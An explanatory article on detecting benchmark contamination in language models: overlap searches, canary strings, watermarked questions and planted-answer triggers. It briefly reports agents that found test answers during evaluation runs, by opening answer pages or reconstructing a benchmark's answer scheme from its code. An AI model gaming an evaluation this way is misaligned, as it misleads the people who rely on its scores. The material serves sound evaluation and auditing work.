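# Telling memorised benchmark scores from generalisation, and what out-of-distribution results show

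## What a benchmark score is meant to show, and how prior exposure undermines it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called the test set, with a rule for scoring the answers. Each question or task is a test item. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which learn to predict text from very large collections of it. GSM8K, for example, contains grade-school arithmetic word problems, and a model earns a point for each final number that matches the answer key. Companies quote such scores when they release a model, and buyers, researchers and governments read them as evidence of what the model can do.

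A model can score highly on a benchmark because it can do the task, or because its training data contained the questions or something close enough to them. The second case is usually called contamination, a term that covers any route by which information about test items or their answers reaches a model other than through the ability the benchmark tests. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. Gains over time are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but we can't tell from those two figures alone how much of the gain came from better engineering.

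### From a score to an ability

If a model answers 90% of a 500-item arithmetic benchmark correctly, the conclusion that it can do grade-school word problems extends that result to questions it has not been asked. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators often present scores as direct measurements when they are inferences, and that each inference presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable at a task.

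The standard statistical interpretation of a benchmark score comes from survey sampling. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions as random draws from an unseen, in principle infinite, population, and the score as an estimate of the model's average over that population. If the model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 90% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 87.4% to 92.6%.

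That interval can be taken at face value only if the items are a representative sample of the questions the claim is about and the model has not already seen them. Even without contamination, the sample can be unrepresentative. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 12.3% drew their items only from readily accessible datasets. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good AIME score would not predict performance on larger numbers.

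Prior exposure can inflate a benchmark score without the error bar reflecting it. Suppose a model would answer 70% of fresh questions correctly, but its training data contained two-thirds of the test items and it reproduces those answers perfectly. Its expected score is 2/3 × 100% + 1/3 × 70% = 90%, yet the evaluator reports a standard error of only 1.3 points. A benchmark of 5,000 items would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points, but if two-thirds of those items had also leaked, the estimate would still be 20 points too high.

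Training data here means all the text a model learns from, both in pre-training (the first large pass over text) and in post-training (later stages such as fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning). A held-out item is a test item kept out of the training data. Memorisation means retaining particular training texts well enough to reproduce them or their answers. Generalisation means succeeding on items that the training data did not contain. This last definition is loose, because an unseen item may differ from a seen one by a single digit or may resemble nothing in the training data.

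A benchmark might include this word problem: *A baker fills 6 boxes with 8 rolls each, then sells 15 rolls. How many rolls are left?* The answer is 6 × 8 − 15 = 33.

A model that recalls the item outputs 33 because a training text had 33 after those words. If the 8 is changed to a 9, it may well output 33 again, though the right answer is now 39. A model that matches templates can handle the 9, because it has learned from many similar stories about packing and selling that the three numbers go into *a* × *b* − *c*. But if the original problem also mentions that 5 of the rolls have seeds, which doesn't affect the answer, this model may subtract the 5 too and answer 28. A model that solves the problem works from the quantities and how they relate, so it ignores the seeds. It can also solve the reverse problem, which asks how many boxes there were if each held 8 rolls and 33 rolls remain after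 a sale of 15. The answer is (33 + 15) ÷ 8 = 6.

All of these give 33 on the original wording. The same model may recall one item and solve the next, so these are not three kinds of model.

### Five routes of exposure

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by what the leaked information is about and when it reaches the model. The five routes they name are direct, derivative, temporal, distributional and acquired.

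In **direct** exposure, the training data contains the test item itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a probe of four base models (models released after pre-training only). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep generating after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to produce more of the test set. Across the whole probe, it reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, including the misspelling "examble", and 80.1% of the GSM8K test questions with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% and 0.8%. The prompts contained no part of the matched items, so it is hard to explain the ERNIE result except by training on the test set. Besides exact duplicates, which are training texts that contain an item word for word apart from formatting,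 Angulo and colleagues count paraphrases and translations as direct exposure. In borderline cases, they ask whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure.

**Derivative** exposure occurs when a model has seen the material an item was written from. If a hospital built a private genomics benchmark from published case reports, a model could answer from the reports on the web even if the questions never leaked. A similar problem affected SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs reported in open-source Python projects and runs hidden tests on the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django whose tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 used information from Django's release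 notes and correctly recalled that the parameter was introduced in version 4.1. The benchmark had also leaked directly, since every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or verbatim details of the problem statement for certain tasks.

Temporal exposure occurs when a model's training data includes the outcome it is asked to forecast. A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. An evaluator may ask for a forecast using only what people knew in early 2023, but a model with a 2024 cutoff may recall the reported result. If the question is newly written, searching the training data for matching text would not reveal the problem. Outcomes can also leak through the choice of questions,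 even when they are absent from the training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set restricted to questions that had resolved by January 2024. A question with a 2036 deadline could have resolved that early only if the event had already happened, so its inclusion reveals the answer. At least 3.8% of that dataset had this flaw.

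Exposure is **distributional** when the test questions are new and secret, but the training data held so many of the same pattern that the model can bypass the reasoning the test was meant to require, as in the *a* × *b* − *c* case above. Angulo and colleagues set no threshold for how much similarity is too much, because that depends on the ability claimed, but they note that training on merely similar data can inflate a score. A semantic duplicate is a training text that is worded differently from a test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the item. Contamination by such texts is called soft contamination. The exposure is direct if someone made the duplicate by rewriting the test item, and distributional if a textbook author happened to invent an equivalent problem, which keeping the test secret would not have prevented.

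**Acquired** exposure happens while the test is running. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web before it answers, on medical benchmarks. On one of them, MedMCQA, it opened pages that gave away the answers to 507 of 2,089 questions. It scored 97.5% on questions where it found the answer this way but did not trigger a separate check for leaked question text, and 90.2% on questions where its search results showed no trace of the benchmark. It is doubtful that the two groups are equally hard, since widely copied exam questions may be easier. An agent does not always need the web to find answers. In July 2026, agents being evaluated at OpenAI on a cybersecurity benchmark worked out the scheme that generated each task's answer, which was recoverable from the benchmark's published code.

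The point of sorting the routes this way is that each calls for a different remedy.

| Route | What reaches the model | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording | Keeping the item out of training data |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Tracing sources; writing items that require several sources together |
| Temporal | The outcome | Using only events still unresolved at the training cutoff |
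| Distributional | The pattern | Altering or regenerating items so that they need the same ability |
| Acquired | The answer, during the run | Isolating the test, cleaning its environment, reading the transcripts |

A private test set prevents only direct exposure, although many people consider it the cure for contamination. Unlike the other kinds, acquired exposure is specific to a run, so a benchmark's makers cannot rule it out for everyone who later uses the benchmark.

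### What the auditor has access to

An auditor with the training data can search it for test items by shared n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words, tokens or characters) or by similarity of meaning. Developers can do this for their own models, and outsiders can do it for models whose training data is published. The search gives the most direct evidence available of prior exposure, but Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that finding an item in the data does not prove that it affected the model's answer.

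More often, the training data is not public but the model's token probabilities are available. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and text from the training data tends to get higher probabilities than comparable text from elsewhere. Membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest method measures the text's average loss, which is low when the model gives its tokens high probabilities. Min-K% Prob, one of the methods tested in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), uses only the least probable tokens, on the assumption that unfamiliar text usually contains a few very improbable words and memorised text contains fewer. However, plain, formulaic prose is predictable even when it wasn't in the training data, so it can be mistaken for text that was.

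An auditor who can see only a model's outputs can ask it to complete a test item from the opening words, check how consistently it answers over repeated samples, or compare its accuracy on the published items with its accuracy on other questions. The comparison is called a perturbation test if the other questions are altered versions of the published items that require the same ability. Any outsider can run these checks on any model, but lower accuracy on the other questions may also come from greater difficulty or a change in prompt format, not just memorisation. Evidence of exposure acquired during the test is easier to get, because whoever ran the test usually has a log of the pages the model visited and the files it opened.

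Given these limits, "no contamination detected" means only that one method, with one kind of access, found nothing. Ulurmak and Kurban want negative results reported in those terms, not as evidence that the training corpus is clean.

### Writing down the claim

Before choosing among these tests, the auditor should write down the claim that the score has to support. The weakest claim is that the model correctly answers the questions in the benchmark. A stronger claim is that it can also answer new questions of the same kind, such as further word problems from the same authors. The strongest is that it has a wider ability, such as mathematical reasoning.

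Social scientists call a wider ability a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that nobody can measure a construct directly, as they can a person's height. The evidence for it has to come from several different tests that agree. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but are more cautious when people extend the result to "logical reasoning". Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why people so easily extend results this way. Success on a legal benchmark is equally consistent with "general legal reasoning" and with "answering legal questions when the text is supplied". Both descriptions fit every scored item, and they differ only on work that needs, say, live research into current law. Adding more items of the same sort may therefore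 not help decide between them.

The same exposure can therefore invalidate one claim without affecting another. The model whose training data contained two-thirds of the test items does answer 90% of that list correctly, which is enough for someone who needs answers to exactly those questions. As an estimate of its accuracy on new items of the same kind, 90% is 20 points too high. Another model might have trained on none of the items but on many thousands of problems built on the same templates. If it also scores 90% on fresh problems from those templates, the claim about new items holds, but the score no longer supports the claim that the model can reason about quantities in general. The model may still be able to, since exposure removes evidence for an ability without showing that the ability is absent.

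Angulo and colleagues conclude that prior access is contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the claimed ability. GPT-5.2's familiarity with Django's release notes, for example, counts heavily against the claim that it can repair unfamiliar code from a bug report alone. But a company that maintains Django websites and wants a coding assistant that knows the framework's history might reasonably count that familiarity in the model's favour.

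## Searching the training data for test questions

The usual way to look for test questions in training data is an overlap search, which checks whether n-grams from each test item also occur in the corpus. A person can then read the document containing each match. But the result depends on a few settings, and the search cannot detect paraphrased questions.

### How an overlap search works

The auditor first normalises the text, usually by lower-casing it, dropping punctuation and turning line breaks into spaces, so that differences in layout do not hide a match. The auditor then cuts each test item into overlapping n-grams, starting a new one every word or every few words, an interval called the stride.

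Looking up the n-grams requires an index, because a training corpus can run to many terabytes and would take far too long to read for every query. A suffix array is an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the one-word corpus "banana", the sorted entries are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*. The two entries that begin with "ana" are adjacent, so a program can count them without scanning the rest. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an FM-index, a compressed relative of the suffix array that takes up 44% as much space as the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine. Their system counts a 50-character string in a 17-terabyte corpus in under two seconds.

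The last two steps turn the matches into a verdict. OpenAI's early rules needed only one match. According to Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, the company counted a shared 13-gram as contamination for GPT-3 in 2020, and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4 in 2023. Infini-gram mini grades the overlap instead. It takes every 50-character substring of the item that begins at the start of a word and computes

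share found = (substrings that occur in the corpus) ÷ (all substrings taken from the item).

An item is clean if the share is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more. Xu and colleagues took these cut-offs from the developers of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. Their search doesn't normalise the text, so capitals, punctuation and spacing all have to match.

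### One item worked by hand

The previous section used this baker problem: *A baker fills 6 boxes with 8 rolls each, then sells 15 rolls. How many rolls are left?* It has 18 words and 86 characters, and contains six runs of 13 words and eleven runs of 8 words. Nine of its 50-character substrings begin at the start of a word. With a stride of five words, only two of those nine remain.

In this example, the training corpus contains one of the five texts below and no other match. The word runs are normalised before they are compared, but the 50-character substrings are not.

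| Training text | Any shared 13-word run? | Any shared 8-word run? | Share of 50-character substrings, stride of one word | Same, stride of five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes (6 of 6) | Yes (11 of 11) | 9 of 9: dirty | 2 of 2: dirty |
| Copy with a line break between the two sentences | Yes (6 of 6) | Yes (11 of 11) | 3 of 9: suspicious | 1 of 2: suspicious |
| Ends "How many rolls remain?" | Yes (4 of 6) | Yes (9 of 11) | 7 of 9: suspicious | 2 of 2: dirty |
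| Has 9 rolls in each box, not 8 | No (0 of 6) | Yes (4 of 11) | 2 of 9: suspicious | 0 of 2: clean |
| "A baker packs 8 rolls into each of 6 boxes. After selling 15 of them, how many does she have?" | No | No | 0 of 9: clean | 0 of 2: clean |

The third text is the same problem with two words changed at the end. Its share of 78% is just too low to count as dirty, but a threshold of 75% or a longer stride would change the verdict. In the fourth text, one altered digit breaks every 13-word run, because the item is so short that all six runs include that digit. An 8-word rule still catches the text. The claim the auditor wrote down determines whether it should, since a model could learn the template from this text but not the answer. The fifth text has the same answer as the original but shares no run longer than two words with it.

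No value of *n* suits every benchmark. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) concludes that a reasonable *n* depends on the length of the test texts. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a search with every *n* from 6 to 13, which finds more true matches than 13 alone but also more false ones. *Latxa* (2024), which presents a language model for Basque, reports the longest run of words that each item shared with the corpus instead of using a fixed *n*. That would be 16 words for the third text above, 11 for the fourth and 2 for the fifth, which is more informative than labelling each text "contaminated" or "clean".

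### What Infini-gram mini found in 24 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues searched several corpora for up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. Two of the corpora are public training sets, the Pile (text up to 2020) and DCLM-baseline (better-quality web pages up to 2022). The others are unfiltered snapshots from early 2025 by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for seven of the benchmarks.

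| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
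| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

For a model known to have trained on the Pile or DCLM-baseline, these figures are direct evidence that the test items were in its training data. AIME 2024 and GPQA did not exist when the Pile was collected, and copies appear only in the 2025 crawls. The percentages can represent very few items. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 10% of it is three problems.

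A count of zero dirty items can also depend on the threshold. HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, had no dirty items in any of the corpora, but 341 of its 1,000 sampled items were suspicious in DCLM-baseline, meaning that at least a fifth of their substrings appeared there. An auditor who required only one matching substring would have reported at least a third of the benchmark as contaminated.

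### Matches that do not amount to exposure

Some matches are stock phrases. Infini-gram mini found the CommonsenseQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" in a list of unrelated lines of dialogue. Multiple-choice options also cause false matches. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions from MMLU that share the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True" in the same order, which is enough for an n-gram rule to match them. Searching for the question without its options avoids this.

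Other matches are source passages. Many reading tests print a paragraph from a public source and then ask about it, so the paragraph may be in the training data even if the question is not. *Latxa* reports heavy overlap for QNLI, a test whose passages come from Wikipedia, but the developers checked the matches by hand and found no answer labels. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google language model, counts any shared n-gram as an overlap. By that rule, 3,013 of the 3,270 items in BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, overlapped with the training data, compared with only 3 of 100 in COPA, whose items are a sentence or two long.

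The highest figure that Xu and colleagues report is 40.1%, for SQuAD in DCLM-baseline. For reading tests, they searched for the passages rather than the questions, so this figure does not show that any SQuAD question leaked.

A question can also appear without its answer. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each dirty item with about 850 characters of the matching document, and asked it to sort the matches. In DCLM-baseline, it found the question with the exact correct answer in 82.6% of cases and with no answer in 10.9%. In the first 2025 crawl, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. False matches made up 1% to 3%. These shares are rough. The model would miss an answer key further down the page, outside the 850 characters. The 82.6% must also include some matches where the answer is only part of a reading-test passage, because such passages account for more than a quarter of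 the dirty items in DCLM-baseline and normally contain the answers to their own questions.

Most of the GSM8K matches in the first 2025 crawl came from a dataset that pairs GSM8K questions with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models can spot mistakes. A model that memorised those pages would do worse on the benchmark, but the search counts them as dirty like any other copy.

### Duplicates that a string search misses

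The line break in the worked example is the mildest reason for a search to miss a match, and normalising the text fixes it. Rewording is harder to catch. Yang and colleagues found that the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, contains the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" The training set, which developers may legitimately use, contains "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The two questions have no more than two consecutive words in common.

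To see how much such texts could matter, Yang and colleagues had a strong language model reword whole test sets. They checked each rewording with a detector, such as an n-gram check, and tried again if it was caught. They then trained small models from Meta's Llama family on the reworded sets. With both questions and options reworded, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on MMLU rose from 54.8% to 85.9% after 16 passes over the data. Its score on GSM8K rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. The coding version, CodeLlama 13B, improved from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0%.

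These scores show what is possible when a model is trained on little besides the test. In ordinary training, a few reworded items lie among trillions of other words, so the scores are weak evidence of the size of the effect there. The researchers also tested how well a 10-gram search could pick out reworded MMLU questions from random pairs, and it caught none. This result follows partly from their procedure, which was designed to discard any rewording that an overlap check could detect.

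Reworded test questions also occur in real training sets. Yang and colleagues searched two datasets for text similar in meaning to HumanEval's 164 problems, then used GPT-4 to judge the closest candidates. They found counterparts of 31 problems in a small sample of The Stack, a public collection of code, and of 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by an OpenAI model. One of the 21 asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*. That is an obvious exercise for beginners, so a match of this kind does not imply that someone copied the test.

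Translating test questions removes the textual overlap that a search relies on. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on English training questions mixed with Arabic translations of MMLU's test items, then tested them on the English originals. In all four models, accuracy rose with the number of translated items. Mistral 7B gained most, from 57.7% with none to 69.0% with all of them, and Qwen3 1.7B gained least, from 55.3% to 58.1%. Results were mixed on XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage, and Mistral's score fell sharply when all the translated items were included. Abbas and colleagues suggest that seeing a question in advance helps less when the model still has to find the answer in a text.

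An auditor therefore has to search in every language that the training data contains. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes such a check on a bilingual training set. The check found no 13-gram shared between the English half and two English tests. However, 175 of 450 logic items shared a 13-gram with the training data, because the developers had drawn both from the same pool of puzzles. Their original script had checked the other sources for overlap but skipped this pool because they assumed it was used only for testing.

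### The reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

A similar assumption went wrong in July 2026 with Soofi S, a German and English language model built by a consortium of German research institutes and companies. When the consortium released Soofi S on 13 July, it credited its choice of data for the model's 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions, and developers usually quote results on Diamond, its most strictly vetted subset.

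Part of that data was QA-base, a collection of reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and machine-translated German. It was meant to draw only on the benchmarks' training questions. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that people outside the project found reworded GPQA test questions in the published dataset, including some from GPQA Diamond. The consortium confirmed this and traced the error to its software, which had selected data by the name "train". GPQA has no training questions, but its test questions have that name by default on Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets.

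The second of the model's three training phases included ten passes over QA-base, which made up about 0.05% of the text in that phase. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the phase, without a jump that might have alerted the developers. Its score on HumanEval, which the leak did not affect, rose by 18.3 points over the same period. Nobody trained a second model without the leaked questions, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the 11-point rise on GPQA Diamond.

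Outsiders could find the fault without the model because they could read its training data. The model card, Soofi Project's *Soofi S Base*, describes the weights as a closed beta for selected partners but states that about 99% of the training mixture is publicly obtainable. From that data, people could establish which benchmark had leaked, in which languages, how often it appeared in training and why. A later audit found three more benchmarks with the same labelling problem: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. The consortium had not reported scores on those, but anyone who tests Soofi S on them now knows to discount the result.

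A member of the consortium told The Decoder that the episode shows the open approach working. That is fair, although the developers had the same files and missed the problem until after they had published the score. They have since withdrawn their GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all the models they compared. Instead of selecting data by label, they now use a checked list of permitted data, which addresses the cause. They also added an n-gram search against their test questions, but it might well have missed these ones, since they were reworded and half of the collection was in German.

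### Searching the public web instead

Outsiders who cannot get a model's training data often search public web crawls instead. A match shows that a test item was publicly available, and the matching page shows whether its answer was too. Xu and colleagues traced matches to a competition's problem archive, a blog post that printed a GPQA question with permission, research papers that quoted test items as examples, and datasets derived from other benchmarks. If the crawl is older than the model's training cutoff, the model could plausibly have been trained on the item, but the developer may never have collected the page or may have filtered it out.

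Even web crawls made a few weeks apart can differ widely in how much of a benchmark they contain. The share of dirty SQuAD items rose from 2.7% in the first 2025 crawl to 33.0% in the second, while the share for GSM8K fell from 5.5% to 0.8%. Two auditors who each searched a different one of these crawls could have reached opposite conclusions about either benchmark.

Finding no test questions on the web is even weaker evidence about what a model trained on, because developers also use code repositories, licensed archives and exercises written by other models. Xu and colleagues found no dirty HumanEval items in the Pile, DCLM-baseline or the first 2025 crawl. But OpenAI reported in 2023 that 25% of HumanEval was in GPT-4's training data, as Yang and colleagues note. OpenAI's looser rule may explain part of that gap, but it cannot explain how the Baidu model reproduced nearly the whole benchmark.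 GPQA looked nearly as clean as HumanEval, with at most 2% of its items dirty in either of the two crawls, but searching those crawls would not have revealed the reworded copies in QA-base.

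## Canary strings and other marks planted in a benchmark

A benchmark's makers can prepare for leaks by marking the files before publishing them. The simplest mark is a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else. Model developers can use it to keep the benchmark out of their training data, and outsiders can later use it to check whether the developers kept it out. Other marks are part of the questions or answers and support a statistical test for leaks.

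### How a canary string works

The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tasks from 2022. Alice Blair, in *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, explains that the string was meant to appear in the tasks and in discussions of the benchmark. Before training, a developer drops every document that contains the string, which doesn't require a copy of the test. Many later benchmarks include the BIG-bench string in their own canaries, so filtering on it also removes tests the developer has never heard of.

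Checking a model for a canary string is closer to the original use of canaries, in privacy research. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) traces the idea to Carlini and colleagues, who inserted random sequences into training data to measure how much a model memorised. To check a released model, an outsider asks it for the string, or supplies the words that usually introduce the string and lets the model continue. Web search has to be off so that the model can't look the string up. Models also generate plausible but incorrect strings, so only an exact match counts.

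An exact match is convincing because nobody could guess a long random string. A code of 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) has 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, so a billion different guesses would have about a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of including the right one. A match on a shorter code is weaker evidence. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether models discriminate in hiring, lending and medical triage, has a canary with only six random hexadecimal digits. These allow about 17 million values, so a million different guesses would have a 6% chance of including the right one.

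The string's placement also matters. *AgentFairBench* puts its canary in every private test item but not in the public ones, so that a model that reproduces it would reveal a leak of the private set. However, the string also appears in the benchmark's public repository, where a model could have learned it. A second string that appeared only in the private items would avoid this problem.

Canaries can also catch an agent that finds answers while the test is running. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random values in parts of the test environment that an honest solver has no reason to read. If the agent outputs one of them, the evaluator should not trust its score.

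### The BIG-bench canary in released models

Blair lists five models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The last two came out in November 2025, so the list does not cover the current generation.

If a model reproduces the string without looking it up, the developer did not remove every document containing it from the training data. That is puzzling in Anthropic's case because, as Blair notes, the company's public statements often strongly imply that it filters out documents containing canaries. The filter may not have covered every source of data, or it may have missed a copy with a line break in the middle of the string, but outsiders can't tell which.

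The result is much weaker evidence that the model trained on test questions. Blog posts about AI evaluations also contain the string, often without any test items, and a model could have learned it from those posts alone. A model that fails to produce the string may still have trained on test questions, either because it saw the string too rarely to memorise it or because its copies of the test lacked the string.

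Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company removes documents that contain the text of benchmark questions, but does not filter on canaries. Under that policy, Gemini 3 Pro could be expected to reproduce the string whether or not any test questions remained in its training data.

Blair thinks Google's method is weaker and would let in three kinds of text: benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude, transcripts of models working through test problems, and discussions such as ornithologists debating the answer to a question about hummingbirds. In the comments on Blair's post, Orr replied that question matching is the stronger filter and should catch the transcripts and the hummingbird discussion whether or not they include a canary. He called it imperfect but "pretty good", and his comments covered only Gemini.

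The evidence on transcripts mostly favours Orr. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on a science benchmark whose questions it was not allowed to publish. The study stored no question text, but an n-gram check found 5,669 matches in 198 of its files because the models had restated the questions in their reasoning. So transcripts do leak test items, but question matching can find them. A canary filter would have missed these files unless someone had added the string. It wouldn't help with the ornithologists either, since they are unlikely to paste a canary into their discussion. Google's filter should catch the question if they quote it, but both filters may fail if they paraphrase it.

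Blair's point about overlooked benchmarks is harder to answer, because a developer cannot match questions it does not have. Filtering on a shared canary string covers that case. The two filters fail in different cases, so there is good reason to use both, as Orr said he would if it were up to him. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, also favours both, and would probably drop any document with the string in case it contained something relevant to the test. Auditors can also test from outside whether a developer filters on the string, but they have no comparably simple check on Google's question matching.

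### Watermarked questions

Anyone who copies a benchmark can delete its canary without touching the questions. A watermark is harder to remove because it is a pattern in the wording. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, used a language model to reword every question before release. At each step, a secret key and the two preceding tokens select a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the program makes those tokens more likely. In one reworded question, "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", 73% of the tokens are green, compared with about half in ordinary text.

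A model that trains on these questions picks up a slight bias towards the same green tokens. To detect the bias, the tester runs the published questions through the model and records the token it ranks most likely at each position. The key shows which of these predictions are green. About half should be green if the model never saw the questions, as with coin tosses. In one contaminated model, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/47,000), or 0.23 percentage points, so the 3-point excess is 13 standard errors.

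To see how detection relates to inflated scores, Sander and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens that included the watermarked benchmarks up to 16 times. The table gives the gain in accuracy and the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the watermark had no influence on the model.

| Times included | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
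|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3 points, *p* = 0.001 | +3.1 points, *p* = 0.06 | +5.1 points, *p* = 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | +9.5 points, *p* = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.9 points, *p* = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | +10.2 points, *p* < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, *p* < 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, *p* < 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, *p* < 10⁻¹² |

The test did not detect the 3.1-point gain on ARC-Challenge, which has the least text of the three benchmarks, at the usual threshold of 0.05. Gains of about 10 points gave very different p-values on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, so an auditor cannot infer the size of a gain from the p-value.

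Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is uncontaminated. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models with a threshold of 0.001, and ten of them are contaminated. Even if the test catches all ten, it will also flag about one of the 990 clean models. The chance that a flagged model is clean is then about 1 in 11, not 1 in 1,000.

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) use watermarks differently in *STAMP Your Content*. They reword each question several times, using a different watermark key for each version, then publish one version at random and keep the rest private. Later they compare a model's perplexity on the public and private versions. Perplexity is lower when the model gives a text's tokens higher probabilities. A model that was not trained on the public versions should not have consistently lower perplexity on them, because they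 were chosen at random. Comparing human-written originals with machine rewordings would be less fair, because models tend to have lower perplexity on machine-written text whether or not they were trained on it.

Rastogi and colleagues continued training Pythia 1B, a small open model, on 6.7 billion tokens that included each benchmark question only once. Their test detected all four benchmarks, with p-values from 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ for MMLU to 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ for GSM8K. It correctly detected no contamination in the original Pythia, or when they ran it on questions from the same benchmarks that the contaminated model had not seen. The test also worked with rewordings that had no watermarks, but the p-values were at least 18 times as high.

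Both methods require more than a model's written answers. STAMP needs token probabilities, and Sander and colleagues' test needs the model's predicted next token at every position in the question, so the developer of a closed model may have to run the test. Rewording can also damage a benchmark. Sander and colleagues found that some reworded questions, especially in mathematics, no longer made sense. Models still scored about the same on most of the reworded tests and kept their rankings.

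### Planted answers

Another kind of mark can be detected from the model's answers alone. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds questions that contain a trigger phrase, such as "Go with your gut feeling", and lists a randomly chosen option as correct. The listed answer is usually wrong, so a model is unlikely to favour it unless it was trained on the file. The name comes from the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money.

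With a single trigger phrase, a clean model could match the planted answer by luck. If the model always picks option A when unsure, and the planted answer is drawn at random from ten options, the test would wrongly flag the model one time in ten. Cheng and colleagues therefore use several phrases and draw a planted answer for each one independently. For each phrase, the tester checks whether the option the model chooses most often is the planted one.

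With *B* phrases and *K* options, the number of matches for a clean model follows a binomial distribution with *B* trials and a success probability of 1/*K*. This holds whatever the model's habits, because the planted answers were drawn without regard to them. For eight phrases and ten options, the probability of at least seven matches is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷,

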